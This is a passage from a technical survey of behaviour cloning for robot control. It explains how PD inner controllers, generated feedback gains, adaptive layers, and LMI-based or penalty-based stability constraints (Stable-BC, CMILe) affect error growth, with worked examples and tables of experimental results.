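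The amount of data is a better explanation. Zhang and colleagues used 50 or 100 demonstrations, and in the furniture task blocks also helped with 100 demonstrations from the simple script. With more data, the clone responds more like the expert in the states it reaches, so frequent feedback helps instead of harming. The results of Lazzati and colleagues, who used 50 demonstrations per task, also fit this explanation. The advantage of blocks correlated little with their measure of how much each demonstrator relied on the past, and blocks sometimes helped considerably where that measure was close to zero.

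The scripted experts do not perfectly isolate the effect of hidden information. In one of the four tasks, Zeng and colleagues added noise to the script's actions because perfect demonstrations would have covered too narrow a range of states. This noise already gave the clone some protection against compounding error. If a noise-free expert always kept the system close to its target, its clone might still benefit from executing actions in blocks, even with many demonstrations.

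Stability therefore probably accounts for part of the benefit when demonstrations are few and the plant does not amplify errors much. With larger numbers of human demonstrations, hidden information appears to matter more, and a longer history addresses that more directly. The exact guarantee of Zhang and colleagues does not explain why short blocks succeed in tasks like those Goyal measured, where errors rarely shrank within 24 steps. Slower error growth between observations is a more plausible explanation.

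The stability theory applies when an engineer clones a software controller from full state measurements, because such an expert often has no hidden information. Executing actions in blocks then does little harm if the plant settles quickly by itself, but is dangerous if it does not. Repeating the tool-hang experiment with several hundred demonstrations would show whether blocks still help once the clone has enough data to respond correctly at every step.

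## Putting a stabilising controller beneath the learned policy

Executing actions in blocks works best on a plant that settles by itself. Engineers can often give a plant this property by placing a fast inner controller between the clone and the motors. The clone outputs a target, such as the joint angles an arm should have, perhaps 50 times a second. The inner controller then computes, perhaps 1,000 times a second, the motor torques that pull the arm towards the target. The plant that the clone controls is now the arm together with its inner controller. Zhang and colleagues point out that this combined plant is incrementally stable from position command to state, so a policy that clones position commands acts on an open-loop stable plant.

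A clone can still destabilise a stable plant, as the two plants with identical recordings showed. But the engineer now chooses the inner controller's gains, which determine how strongly the plant responds to the clone's mistakes.

### How a position controller passes on errors

The usual inner controller for a robot arm is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller. For a single joint with mass m, position q and target a, it produces the motion

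m q̈ = K_p(a − q) − K_d q̇

where q̇ is the velocity and q̈ the acceleration. The stiffness K_p acts like a spring between the joint and its target, and the damping K_d resists movement. Real arms add a term that cancels gravity.

Suppose the expert's target a* produces the motion q*, and the clone's target is a* + ξ. Subtracting one equation of motion from the other gives the position error e = q − q*:

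m ë + K_d ė + K_p e = K_p ξ

If ξ is zero, the error dies out for any positive stiffness and damping. On the left side of the equation, stiffness pulls the joint back, and on the right it turns the clone's error into a force. Damping appears only on the left, where it removes energy from the error.

The net effect is easiest to calculate when ξ is white noise of intensity σ², so that the errors at different moments are independent. In the steady state, the averages of e², eė and ė² no longer change. The first condition makes the average of eė zero. The other two give

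E[ė²] = (K_p/m) E[e²] and 2(K_d/m) E[ė²] = (K_p/m)² σ²

Combining them gives the variance of the position error:

Var(e) = σ²K_p / (2K_d)

The mass cancels, so halving the stiffness or doubling the damping halves the variance, which *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) first showed for cloned policies. If the clone updates its target every Δt seconds and each separate error has variance σ², the result is approximately Δt times this formula.

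The formula does not cover persistent errors. If ξ is constant, the joint comes to rest at e = ξ, whatever the gains. A position controller smooths out a clone's jitter but does not reduce its bias.

The clone's errors may also depend on the state. If its target shifts by s for every unit the joint deviates, the spring term becomes K_p(1 − s)e, and the loop is unstable when s is above 1. When s equals 1, as when the clone sets its target relative to the joint's current position, nothing pulls the joint back and a displacement persists. The inner controller is stable in all these cases, but the clone removes the spring's effect by moving the target with the error.

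### When the higher validation loss is safer

Validation loss measures the clone's errors before they reach the inner controller. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, bounds what happens afterwards. A run fails if the position error reaches a size r at any time in T steps. Let H_k be the matrix that turns an error in the clone's target into the position error k steps later. The *amplification* is

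Γ = ‖H₁‖² + ‖H₂‖² + … + ‖H_T‖²

For an arm with n joints, a validation loss L and an allowance ε for the difference between held-out data and operation, the result is

probability of failure ≤ 2n(T + 1) exp(−r² / (2nΓ(L + ε)))

The bound holds with high probability over the training data. The amplification Γ multiplies the loss, so halving the loss does not lower the bound if the new gains double Γ. Seo assumes that the errors are independent, average zero and are rarely extreme, and that a linear model describes the arm near the expert's motion.

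Seo first simulated a single joint of mass 1 with 50 target updates per second. The clone's errors had a standard deviation of 1 in all settings, and a run failed if the position error reached 0.3 within a second. The failure rate was 1% with K_p = 50 and K_d = 40, and 75% with K_p = 100 and K_d = 20. Errors died out more slowly in the safer setting, where the loop's spectral radius was 0.974 instead of 0.819, but they built up much less because they entered the loop much more weakly.

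Seo then trained neural network clones for a simulated Panda arm that picks up a can and puts it down elsewhere. All clones learned from the same expert motions, with the targets recalculated for each pair of gains. The table gives averages over three networks per setting. The damping ratio is K_d/(2√(mK_p)), and a joint with a ratio below 1 overshoots its target. The predicted variance is the validation loss times K_p/(2K_d), calculated here for a joint of unit mass and scaled so that the first row equals 1.

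| Setting | K_p | Damping ratio | Validation loss | Predicted variance | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, heavily damped | 50 | 2.0 | 0.679 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Stiff, heavily damped | 200 | 2.0 | 0.382 | 1.1 | 1.3% |
| Compliant, lightly damped | 50 | 0.5 | 0.714 | 4.2 | 21.3% |
| Stiff, lightly damped | 200 | 0.5 | 0.270 | 3.2 | 89.3% |

An engineer who chose by validation loss would pick the stiff, lightly damped setting, which has the lowest loss but fails most often. Its loss is 40% of that in the compliant, heavily damped setting, but its K_p/(2K_d) is eight times as large (7.07 versus 0.88), so its predicted variance is 3.2 times as large.

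The simple formula does not rank all four settings correctly. With light damping, reducing the stiffness from 200 to 50 halves K_p/K_d but raises the loss 2.6-fold, so the formula predicts that the compliant clone will do worse. But the compliant clone failed much less often. Seo's own product gives the right order, but it uses the clone's response to a small pulse during operation and the clone's loss on states near its own runs. An engineer can therefore calculate it only after the clone has controlled the plant, at least in simulation.

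The failure threshold was also very high. A run failed only when the joint error reached 4.6, and even in the safest setting the peak error averaged 2.75. If these figures are in radians, the 2.75 average is about 60 degrees for each of the arm's seven joints. The experiment supports the ranking of the extreme settings but gives little evidence of how well the clones placed the can.

### Gains and task success

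Bronars and colleagues measured success directly, in six simulated tasks. They had to change the gains without changing the demonstrated motion, so they recorded the expert's torques τ at 500 Hz and calculated the targets that would produce the same torques under each pair of gains:

a = q + (τ + K_d q̇)/K_p

They replayed these targets at 50 Hz, kept the successful runs and trained a separate clone for each pair of gains. The formula also suggests why compliant settings are harder to fit. For a joint at rest, a torque of 5 requires a target 0.05 away from the joint when K_p is 100, but 0.5 away when K_p is 10.

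The table compares the compliant, heavily damped region of gains with all other settings, based on 100 runs per pair of gains.

| Task | Success, compliant and heavily damped | Success, other gains |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a dishwasher | 70.1% | 45.6% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 35.1% | 16.5% |
| Hanging a mug | 62.4% | 40.9% |
| Unloading a dish rack | 12.7% | 6.9% |
| Loading a dish rack | 28.2% | 14.8% |
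| Stacking blocks | 85.1% | 39.0% |

The difference was statistically significant in every task, even though the compliant clones had higher validation losses. To isolate the cause, Bronars and colleagues replayed fixed sequences of targets, adding random noise matched in size to the clones' average validation loss. Success rates stayed high with compliant settings, while stiff settings failed completely. The targets in this test did not depend on the state, so the difference must come from the inner controller.

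However, the noise was the same for every setting, whereas real compliant clones make larger errors. Halving K_p/K_d reduces the position variance only if the validation loss less than doubles, which the theory does not guarantee. Bronars and colleagues rely on the task results to show that the weaker error amplification outweighs the added difficulty of fitting the policy.

In further tests on block stacking, compliant gains remained better with other network types, with less data, with single actions instead of sequences of actions, and at 10 instead of 50 updates per second. The researchers also recorded 100 demonstrations at each of the four extreme settings on a real Franka arm, and the compliant, heavily damped setting again gave the best clone. In a separate study, twelve people completed 1,297 trials of pushing a box by remote control and had no more trouble with these gains than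 with others. Yet the robots in several large public datasets followed their commands so closely that their gains were probably stiff.

An arm with low stiffness can still resist pushes if its policy reacts to them. Bronars and colleagues showed this with two policies trained by reinforcement learning. One policy's inner controller had 1/32 the stiffness of the other's, but that policy resisted pushes about five times as strongly because it moved its targets to counter them. A clone would have to learn such reactions from the demonstrations.

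### Generating the inner controller with the trajectory

Fixed gains suit an arm with good joint motors, but other plants need different corrections at different points of a motion. In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, the clone therefore generates the local controller too. For each time step in a block, it outputs an action ū, a reference state x̄ and a gain matrix K̄. The plant then receives

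u = ū + K̄(x − x̄)

The clone still plans in blocks, but the feedback acts at every step within a block. On the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), executing 12 raw actions that are each off by d pushes the state up to 40d from its intended path. With a feedback gain of K̄ = −0.7, any existing error halves at each step, and the total stays below 3.4d even if both ū and x̄ are off by d.

The training data come from a *synthesis oracle*, a procedure that takes a recorded trajectory and returns local controllers that stabilise the plant around it. If engineers know the plant's equations, they can linearise them along the trajectory and find the controllers' gains by solving a Riccati equation, a standard calculation in optimal control. This works only if the equations are smooth and some controller can stabilise the linearised plant.

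Most earlier guarantees assumed that the expert's closed loop brings nearby runs together. A person who walks around an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right does not meet that assumption, because two runs that start in almost the same place can end far apart. With a synthesis oracle, the system only has to be stable around each demonstration, and the engineer's calculation ensures this.

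#### Smoothing the choice between demonstrations

The clone must still choose which demonstration to follow, and a tiny deviation could make it change sides in front of the obstacle. The researchers require the probabilities of its choices to change gradually with the observation, much like the smoothness condition of Cao and Xie for rounded actions. They achieve this with noise:

1. During training, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each observation, but leave the local controllers unchanged.
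2. In operation, add noise of the same size to each observation before passing it to the clone.

Any policy becomes smooth when its input contains such noise, because a small deviation barely changes the distribution of the noisy observations.

Adding noise in operation also keeps the clone's inputs consistent with its training. A clone trained on noisy observations learns to guess the original state behind each observation, and generates the controllers for that state. With noise added again in operation, the guessed states have the same distribution as the expert's states. Each guess is usually within about σ of the true state, and the local controllers remove the difference.

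The guarantee concerns each moment separately. For every time step, the expert's and clone's runs can be paired so that their states and actions differ by more than a tolerance ε with probability at most a constant times

Hε√τ · (√d + log(1/ε)) + total generation error

H is the number of blocks, τ is the number of past states the clone sees, and d is the number of state variables. The generation error is the sum, over all blocks, of the probability that the clone's local controllers are off by more than ε². Errors grow only linearly with the number of blocks, even if the plant is unstable without control.

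The bound is less impressive numerically than in form. With 100 blocks, one state variable, one observed state, a tolerance of 0.001 and all constants equal to 1, the first term is already 0.79. The clone may also match the expert at each moment without reproducing whole trajectories. For example, it could switch from a left-hand to a right-hand path, provided the proportion of runs on each path still matches the expert's at each moment. Matching whole trajectories requires further assumptions, including a limit on the expert's memory.

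#### Tests of generated gains and smoothing

The researchers tested the generated gains on a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, using demonstrations from a model predictive controller. A clone trained on one demonstration with generated gains and strong smoothing did better on average than a clone trained on the raw actions of ten demonstrations without smoothing, although the first clone's results varied widely between training runs. The gains need no extra work from the expert, but they gave the first clone information about the plant's equations that the second did not have.

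For three manipulation tasks (pushing a T-shaped block, moving a can and fitting a square nut), the researchers used fixed position-control gains and tested only the smoothing. At larger noise levels, clones that received noise in both training and operation did much better than clones that received it only in training. They did slightly better than clones without noise, and only in a few cases. These results are good evidence for using the same noise in training and operation, but only weak evidence that these tasks need smoothing.

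### Cancelling disturbances with an adaptive layer

The synthesis oracle relies on a model of the plant, and a real plant never matches its model exactly. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, combine a clone trained with TaSIL, the derivative-matching method, with an adaptive controller that compensates for the difference. The adaptive controller has three parts:

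1. A predictor calculates the plant's motion from the known model and the actions sent.
2. An adaptation rule compares this prediction with the measured state and estimates the unmodelled force.
3. A low-pass filter removes rapid fluctuations from the estimate, and the controller subtracts the result from the clone's action.

On the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w, where w is a steady wind of 0.01, the state settles at 0.02 under the expert's gain of −0.7. The predictor calculates the next state as 1.2x + u, but the measured state is 0.01 higher. Subtracting 0.01 from later actions lets the state return to zero.

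The adaptive layer does not correct the clone's own errors. If the clone uses a gain of −0.15, the state grows by 5% a step, but the predictor takes the clone's action as an input and predicts exactly this growth. The adaptive layer therefore cancels only the wind. Protection against the clone's errors has to come from training with TaSIL.

This division of work also appears in the certificate. Let ρ₁ bound the distance between clone and expert on the nominal model, and let ρ₂ bound the distance between the real plant and that model when the clone controls both. By the triangle inequality, the expected distance between the real plant under the clone and the expert's run is at most

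ρ₁ + ρ₂

With n demonstrations, ρ₁ shrinks roughly like log(n)/n. More demonstrations do not reduce ρ₂, which depends on the size of the disturbances and the settings of the adaptive controller.

To calculate the certificate, engineers must know how the actions enter the plant, how fast the unmodelled forces can grow with the state, and how quickly the expert's loop brings nearby runs together. They also need bounds on the slopes of both policies and, for TaSIL, the expert's derivatives. The proof also requires the nominal plant to stay bounded under the clone, which TaSIL does not directly ensure. Gahlawat and colleagues avoid this difficulty by measuring the distance to expert runs that begin at the starting states in the training data, so the certificate does not extend to expert runs from new starting states.

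The design was tested on one simulated plant with four state variables, using 20 demonstrations. On its own, the clone did well on the nominal model, but the added disturbances destabilised the plant. With the adaptive layer, the plant remained stable and the distance to the expert stayed bounded. The plant had four actions for its four state variables, so the controller could oppose a disturbance in any direction, but most vehicles and robots have fewer actions than state variables.

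The adaptive method has a longer record. *L1-DRAC* (Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, 2025) cites flights of its predecessor on a NASA subscale aircraft, a Learjet and several drones. These flights support the adaptive layer but are not evidence about cloned policies.

*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* trains the clone to handle the deviations that remain. Its training objective penalises the worst expected mismatch over all distributions of states within a chosen distance of the expert's run, and includes a safety term. The expert's actions are unknown away from the run, so the method extrapolates them from the expert's recorded derivatives. The clone matches the expert over a wider region only where this extrapolation is accurate. The method also assumes that the system follows a known linear model, apart from disturbances, and the researchers demonstrated it in simulations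 of a drone avoiding unsafe regions.

### Limits of the inner controller

When an arm presses on a table, it cannot reach a target below the surface, so an error in the target becomes a force instead of a displacement. A target one centimetre too low produces 2 newtons of force at a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, but 50 newtons at 5,000. Contact also changes the equations of motion abruptly, so a linear model around the demonstration does not describe what happens when the arm touches the surface slightly too early or too late. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* describes stabilisation through contact as an outstanding challenge.

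A controller that is stable in theory can fail because of motor limits. Suppose the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) accepts actions only between −1 and 1. From a state of 5, the strongest correction leaves it at 5, and from any state above 5 it diverges under every controller. Saturation can also hinder learning. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that capping torques in simulation distorted the relation between the policy's actions and the robot's motion. The researchers applied torque limits only on the real robot. They trained their policies by reinforcement learning, but a cloned policy would face the same distortion if its errors drove the motors to limits that the demonstrations never reached.

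Delay can destabilise the loop when the clone reacts strongly to the state. A joint with a damping ratio of at least 0.71 never swings further than its target when the target oscillates. So the loop is stable at any delay if the clone reacts only to position and moves its target by less than the joint deviates. Bronars and colleagues observed rapid oscillation when they moved reinforcement-learning policies from simulation to a real arm, mostly with stiff, heavily damped gains. The inner controller was stable under smooth commands and oscillated only when the policy reacted to the state. Reducing the policy's update rate from 100 to 10 per second cut the share of oscillating runs from 21.8% to 5.0%, probably because the joints had time to settle between commands. The slower rate is unsuitable for tasks that need quick reactions.

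The inner controller also stabilises only what it measures and can move. Suppose an arm balances a one-metre pole with its weight at the top. The joints may follow their targets perfectly, but the pole's tilt still doubles about every 0.22 seconds unless the targets respond to the tilt. A humanoid can also hold every joint at the commanded angle while it falls over. In such tasks, the clone still has to learn the stabilising response, and demonstrations from an expert that keeps the pole almost upright contain little information about that response.

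## Fitting the controller under a stability constraint

An inner controller cannot balance a pole on the end of an arm, but an engineer with a model of the arm and pole can rule out clones that would let the pole fall. For a linear plant, the engineer can minimise the same action error as in behaviour cloning, but only over gain matrices K for which A + BK is stable.

### Turning stability into a linear condition

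Searching among these matrices is awkward because the average of two stabilising gain matrices can be destabilising. The earlier plant has A = diag(1.2, 0.9) and B equal to the identity. The gain matrix with rows (−1.2, 4) and (0, −0.9) gives a closed loop with rows (0, 4) and (0, 0). The one with rows (−1.2, 0) and (4, −0.9) gives rows (0, 0) and (4, 0). Each loop brings every state to zero in two steps, but the average of the two gain matrices gives a loop with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), which doubles deviations at each step. The straight line between two stabilising gains can therefore leave the stabilising set, so the set is not convex, and optimisation over it can stop at a poor solution.

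A *quadratic Lyapunov function* offers a way round this. It has the form V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive everywhere except at the target. A linear loop is stable exactly when some such P makes V fall at every step:

P − (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) ≻ 0

The symbol ≻ 0 means that the matrix on the left is positive definite. V can fall even while the distance from the target grows. For example, the earlier stable loop with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) maps (0, 1) to (10, 0.5), which is about ten times further from the target. With P = diag(1, 200), V falls from 200 to 150 in that step and keeps falling on later steps.

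The condition is still not convex, because it multiplies the unknowns P and K together. Havens and Hu remove the products with a standard change of variables:

1. Use the Schur complement, a rule for block matrices, to rewrite the condition. The block matrix with rows (P⁻¹, (A + BK)P⁻¹) and (P⁻¹(A + BK)ᵀ, P⁻¹) must be positive definite.
2. Define Q = P⁻¹ and L = KQ, so that (A + BK)P⁻¹ becomes AQ + BL.
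3. Require the block matrix with rows (Q, AQ + BL) and ((AQ + BL)ᵀ, Q) to be positive definite.

The last condition is a *linear matrix inequality* (LMI), because Q and L enter it only linearly. The pairs (Q, L) that satisfy it form a convex set, and the gains K = LQ⁻¹ they give are exactly the stabilising ones. For the one-variable plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), the LMI requires Q to be positive and L to lie between −2.2Q and −0.2Q, which is a wedge in the plane of Q and L. Dividing by Q gives the range of stabilising gains, −2.2 < K < −0.2.

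The difficulty now moves to the objective. As a function of K, the squared action error is a simple bowl with no false minima. In the new variables it becomes

(1/N) Σ ‖LQ⁻¹x_k − u_k‖²

which divides one unknown by another and is no longer convex.

### Safety without fidelity

In the two-variable example, the demonstrations don't reveal the expert's first gain, which is −0.7. A diagonal clone is stable only if its first gain is between −2.2 and −0.2. This constraint excludes the minimum-norm clone, but every gain in this range still fits the recordings exactly. A clone with a first gain of −2.0, for example, overshoots the target at every step, whereas the expert approaches it from one side.

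A weight penalty makes the choice worse, because it pushes the clone's gain to the edge of the permitted range. With a first gain of −0.21, a deviation on the first axis takes 69 steps to halve, versus one under the expert. Engineers can speed up the decay by requiring V to shrink by a fixed factor. If deviations must shrink by at least 20% a step in the long run, the range narrows to between −2.0 and −0.4. But the engineer chooses this requirement, and it adds no information about what the expert would do.

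### Two algorithms

Havens and Hu propose two ways to carry out the constrained fit. *Projected gradient descent* starts from any Q and L that satisfy the LMI. It adjusts them to reduce the action error, moves to the nearest pair that satisfies the LMI, and repeats. Finding the nearest pair is a convex problem.

The *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM) keeps K as a separate unknown and enforces L = KQ gradually:

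1. Hold Q and L fixed, and choose the K that minimises the action error plus a penalty for violating L = KQ.
2. Hold K fixed, and choose Q and L that satisfy the LMI and come as close as possible to L = KQ.
3. Increase the pressure on whatever violation remains, and return to step 1.

Each step is convex, but neither algorithm is certain to find the best stabilising clone. If the engineer stops ADMM early, K may differ slightly from LQ⁻¹, and the stability certificate applies only to LQ⁻¹.

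### Stronger assumptions about the expert

If engineers expect the expert to stabilise plants somewhat different from the model as well, they can narrow the search further. Havens and Hu consider this case and represent the difference as an unknown block Δ, which turns a signal from the loop into an extra input to the plant. The *H-infinity norm* of the rest of the loop is the largest factor by which that part can amplify such an input. If this norm is below γ, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability for every Δ that amplifies by at most 1/γ. The bound on the norm is also an LMI in Q and L.

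For example, suppose the growth factor of the one-variable plant could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5. Then 1/γ is 0.3, and the condition permits gains between −1.9 and −0.5. These are exactly the gains that stabilise every plant in the range.

Palan and colleagues make a different assumption. Their *Kalman constraint* requires the clone to be optimal for some long-run cost of the form xᵀSx + uᵀRu, without specifying the weights S and R in advance. A gain K qualifies if there are matrices P, S and R that satisfy

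S + AᵀP(A + BK) − P = 0 and RK + BᵀP(A + BK) = 0

where R is positive definite and P and S have no negative eigenvalues. These equations again multiply unknowns together, so Palan and colleagues also use ADMM.

The table compares the constraints on the one-variable plant. A weight penalty pushes the clone towards the weak end of the permitted range, and the last column gives the factor that multiplies deviations there.

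| Constraint | Permitted gains | Factor at the weak end |
|---|---|---|
| Stable on the model | −2.2 to −0.2 | 1.00 |
| Stable for growth factors from 0.9 to 1.5 | −1.9 to −0.5 | 0.70 |
| Optimal for a cost that penalises the state | −1.2 to −0.37 | 0.83 |

The Kalman constraint excludes weak and overcorrecting controllers, but it can also exclude the expert. The expert in the first one-variable example had a gain of −0.3, which is not optimal for any quadratic cost. Under this constraint, a clone would have to react more strongly than the expert does.

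The condition "penalises the state" in the table is needed because the published constraint also permits S to be zero. Doing nothing is then optimal, so a gain of zero satisfies the constraint even though the plant diverges. In the two-variable example, the minimum-norm clone diag(0, −0.4) also satisfies the constraint without stabilising the plant, because it is optimal for a cost that ignores the first variable, with S = diag(0, 0.44) and R equal to the identity. To guarantee stability, the cost must penalise every direction that is unstable without control.

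### Results for different experts

In the tests by Palan and colleagues, fitting with the Kalman constraint never produced a clone with infinite cost, whereas plain fitting sometimes did. They tested random plants with four state variables, the Boeing 747 model, and recordings in which each action had a 10% chance of having its sign reversed. The constraint helped most when there were few recordings. However, every expert was an optimal controller with added noise, so the assumption behind the constraint was correct in all three tests.

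Havens and Hu varied the expert in tests on random plants with four state variables and two actions, adding noise to the plant and to the expert's actions. Their first experts were aggressive controllers close to the edge of stability. With 5 to 50 recorded state-action pairs, plain fitting often produced unstable clones, while clones fitted with a stability constraint stayed close to the expert's trajectories. The Kalman constraint also gave stable clones, but these remained much further from the expert because they were biased towards optimal controllers.

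With optimal experts, the ranking changed and the Kalman constraint did best. The stability constraint with ADMM approached its performance as the data increased. Plain fitting failed less often than before, because an optimal expert is well inside the stable range and a moderate gain error does not destabilise its loop.

The third group of experts minimised the H-infinity norm. The robustness constraint kept the norm below the chosen limit in every trial. Clones with only a stability constraint were stable, but with little data they were much more sensitive to model error. Havens and Hu set the limit just above the best achievable norm, which an engineer may not know so precisely.

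These comparisons favour the weakest assumption the engineer can defend. A stronger assumption reduces the data needed if it is true, but biases the clone if it is false. The learner knew A and B exactly in all the tests.

### Nonlinear plants

On a nonlinear plant, a certificate based on a linear model may hold only near the operating point. *Imitation Learning of Stabilizing Policies for Nonlinear Systems* (East, 2021) extends the LMI method to polynomial plants and controllers. The Lyapunov function must still fall along every trajectory, so a certain polynomial must be positive everywhere. This is hard to check in general, so East requires the polynomial to be a *sum of squares*, which guarantees that it is never negative and which a computer can check through an LMI.

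East first tested a nonlinear plant with a linear expert. ADMM came close to the expert within a few iterations, whether it had 10, 100 or 1,000 noisy samples, while projected gradient descent often got stuck. Havens and Hu had found neither algorithm consistently better, so which one works better probably depends on the problem and the settings.

The second test shows how a stability constraint can exclude a stable expert. The plant was a linear oscillator, and the expert was a cubic controller. Proving the expert's stability requires a Lyapunov function of degree four, but the fit allowed only degree two. The fit therefore could not recover the expert, however good the data, and the fitting error remained much higher. East also found that the constraints often had no solution for more complex plants, because they require stability from every starting state.

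### Neural network clones

In *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2020), Yin, Seiler and colleagues avoid this demand by certifying a *region of attraction*, a set of starting states from which the plant returns to its target. Their plant is linear and their clone is a neural network. The network's nonlinear units make certification difficult, so they bound each unit's output between two straight lines.

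The common tanh unit, for instance, lies between lines of slope 0 and 1. For inputs between −2 and 2, it lies between lines of slope 0.48 and 1. An LMI then guarantees that V falls for every function between the lines, and hence for the actual network. For example, a clone might control the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with u = −0.7 tanh(x). Close to the target it behaves like the expert with gain −0.7, but the size of its action can never exceed 0.7. For states between −3.49 and 3.49, the lower line is steep enough to prove stability. Beyond that range the plant diverges, so no global certificate exists.

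For several state variables, the certified region is an ellipsoid that must lie inside limits the engineer sets for the state. The clone is trained for both a small action error and a large ellipsoid. A further change of variables makes the stability condition convex, but fitting the data remains a non-convex problem because the clone is a neural network. Yin and colleagues applied the method to an inverted pendulum, aircraft longitudinal motion and vehicle steering. They report that a clone can have better local stability than a suboptimal expert.

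The guarantee has two drawbacks. Yin and colleagues set all the network's bias terms to zero to keep the target at rest, which they concede is arguably an underuse of neural networks. The LMI also has a row for every state variable and every hidden unit, so solving it takes a lot of computation for large networks.

Vu and colleagues build a similar matrix condition into the training objective of their steering clone. This makes the optimiser less likely to move towards networks that lack a stability certificate and could destabilise the vehicle's yaw, its rotation about the vertical axis.

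### How the expert's stability affects the data required

A stability constraint also makes it possible to bound the number of demonstrations needed. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, by Tu, Robey and colleagues, introduces *incremental gain stability*, a measure of how strongly differences in action separate two runs. Its main parameter is an exponent a of at least 1. The gap between runs closes exponentially when a is 1, but small gaps close much more slowly when a is larger.

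Their example is the plant

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηx(t)|x(t)|^p / (1 + |x(t)|^p) + ηu(t)

for which a = 1 + p. With p = 2 and η = 0.3, a deviation of 10 shrinks by about 30% in one step, but a deviation of 0.1 takes about 500 steps to halve. Small cloning errors therefore have a long time to add up.

Suppose the expert's loop has exponent a, and the fit considers only clones with the same stability constants that match the recordings exactly. To keep the total action error on the clone's own run below ε, it is enough to have a number of demonstrations of order

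q · T^(2a − 2/a) / ε^(2a)

where q is the number of policy parameters and T the length of the run. For a = 1 the length has no effect. For a = 2, a run ten times as long needs 1,000 times as many demonstrations, and halving the error takes 16 times as many instead of four.

#### A constrained relative of DAgger

Tu and colleagues also propose CMILe (constrained mixing iterative learning), which collects data from the clone's own runs as DAgger does. It hands over control gradually:

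1. Run the current policy, which is the expert in the first round, and record what the expert would do in the states it visits.
2. Fit a new policy to these actions, keeping it close to the current one.
3. Blend a share α of the new policy into the current one, subject to the stability constraint, and return to step 1.
4. After the last round, remove what is left of the expert from the blend.

With α = 0.15 and 25 rounds, the expert's remaining share is about 2%. Every policy that runs the plant during training has to be stable, which addresses DAgger's main danger. The proven bound for CMILe is no better than the one for constrained behaviour cloning, although CMILe did better in most experiments.

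The researchers tested the methods on a ten-dimensional version of the plant above, with 250 demonstrations of 100 steps. They added the stability condition as a penalty rather than a hard constraint. The table gives the median distance between the clone's and the expert's final states.

| p | Cloning | Cloning with penalty | CMILe | CMILe with penalty | DAgger | DAgger with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
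| 1 | 0.335 | 0.149 | 0.199 | 0.167 | 0.318 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 1.128 | 0.829 | 1.099 | 0.852 | 0.764 | 0.654 |
| 5 | 2.067 | 1.899 | 1.535 | 1.236 | 0.948 | 0.992 |

All the methods did worse when the expert's loop was less stable, as the theory predicts. The penalty more than halved the error of ordinary cloning for p = 1 but reduced it by only 8% for p = 5. A likely reason is that a condition loose enough to admit a barely stable expert excludes few bad clones.

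Results were similar for a simulated four-legged robot. The faster it had to walk sideways, the less stable the expert became and the sooner the clones fell. Ordinary cloning improved with more data at the slowest speed, but not at the two higher speeds.

#### Is the constraint necessary in practice?

Another test used optimal experts for an unstable linear plant with ten state variables. Tu and colleagues made the experts more fragile by reducing the cost weight on the state. The constraint helped CMILe noticeably only when the expert was fragile and there were few demonstrations. They concluded that explicit constraints seem unnecessary with enough data, and left them out of the robot experiment. But they trained the constrained policies for 1,000 passes through the data and the others for 500, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint. Ordinary cloning did very badly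 on this plant. Even with 200 demonstrations of the least fragile expert, its median final distance from the target was 504.

By contrast, *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* found that stable states were rare. Goyal concludes that imitation alone is unlikely to produce stable loops reliably, and suggests training on disturbed states with recovery actions. CMILe already gives the learner such corrections, which may be why it rarely needed the constraint.

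### Penalising unstable errors near the data

LMIs are impractical for large networks, so Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, use a penalty that is easier to compute. They consider a robot whose state changes at the rate f(x, u). If the robot is a small distance e from a recorded state, that distance changes approximately at the rate

ė = (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂π/∂x) e

The matrix in brackets is the continuous-time counterpart of A + BK, with the slope of the policy π as the gain. It is stable if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. Stable-BC sums the positive real parts at every recorded state and adds the weighted sum to the training loss.

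Many robots also react to objects whose motion they cannot model. In the air-hockey task, the robot sets the paddle's velocity but has no model of the puck's motion. In this case, Stable-BC penalises both instability in the paddle's own motion and the strength of the clone's reaction to the puck. The second penalty limits how much an unfamiliar puck position can disturb the paddle's motion. If this penalty is too strong, the robot ignores the puck, so the designer has to balance it against the action error.

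#### Results in simulation and air hockey

Stable-BC did better than ordinary cloning in every experiment by Mehta and colleagues. A simulated car achieved a lower value of the cost function when crossing an intersection, even when the other driver stopped reacting to it or the car started outside its training region. A simulated quadrotor avoided seven obstacles more reliably when trained on few demonstrations. Stable-BC also reached its best success rate with fewer demonstrations than DART, without disturbing the expert.

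For air hockey, ten people each controlled a robot arm for about two and a half minutes. The researchers trained separate clones on 15, 60 and 120 seconds of each person's data and gave every clone ten attempts to keep hitting the puck. Stable-BC made significantly more consecutive hits with all three amounts of data. With the combined 20 minutes of data from all ten people, both methods did about equally well, but Stable-BC moved more smoothly.

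The *Stable-BC* project page by Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2025) also compares the method with offline reinforcement learning on the intersection task. Stable-BC needed fewer demonstrations to match the demonstrator. With many demonstrations, reinforcement learning could do better, because it also had the task's reward function and could improve on an imperfect demonstrator.

#### What the penalty leaves unproved

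The experiments are good evidence that the penalty helps when data are scarce, but the penalty does not certify that the clone is stable. It is only one term in the loss, so some recorded states may remain unstable after training. It also does not determine how far from the data the linear approximation holds. A certified region of attraction, such as the one *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) computes for a neural controller, would provide this information.

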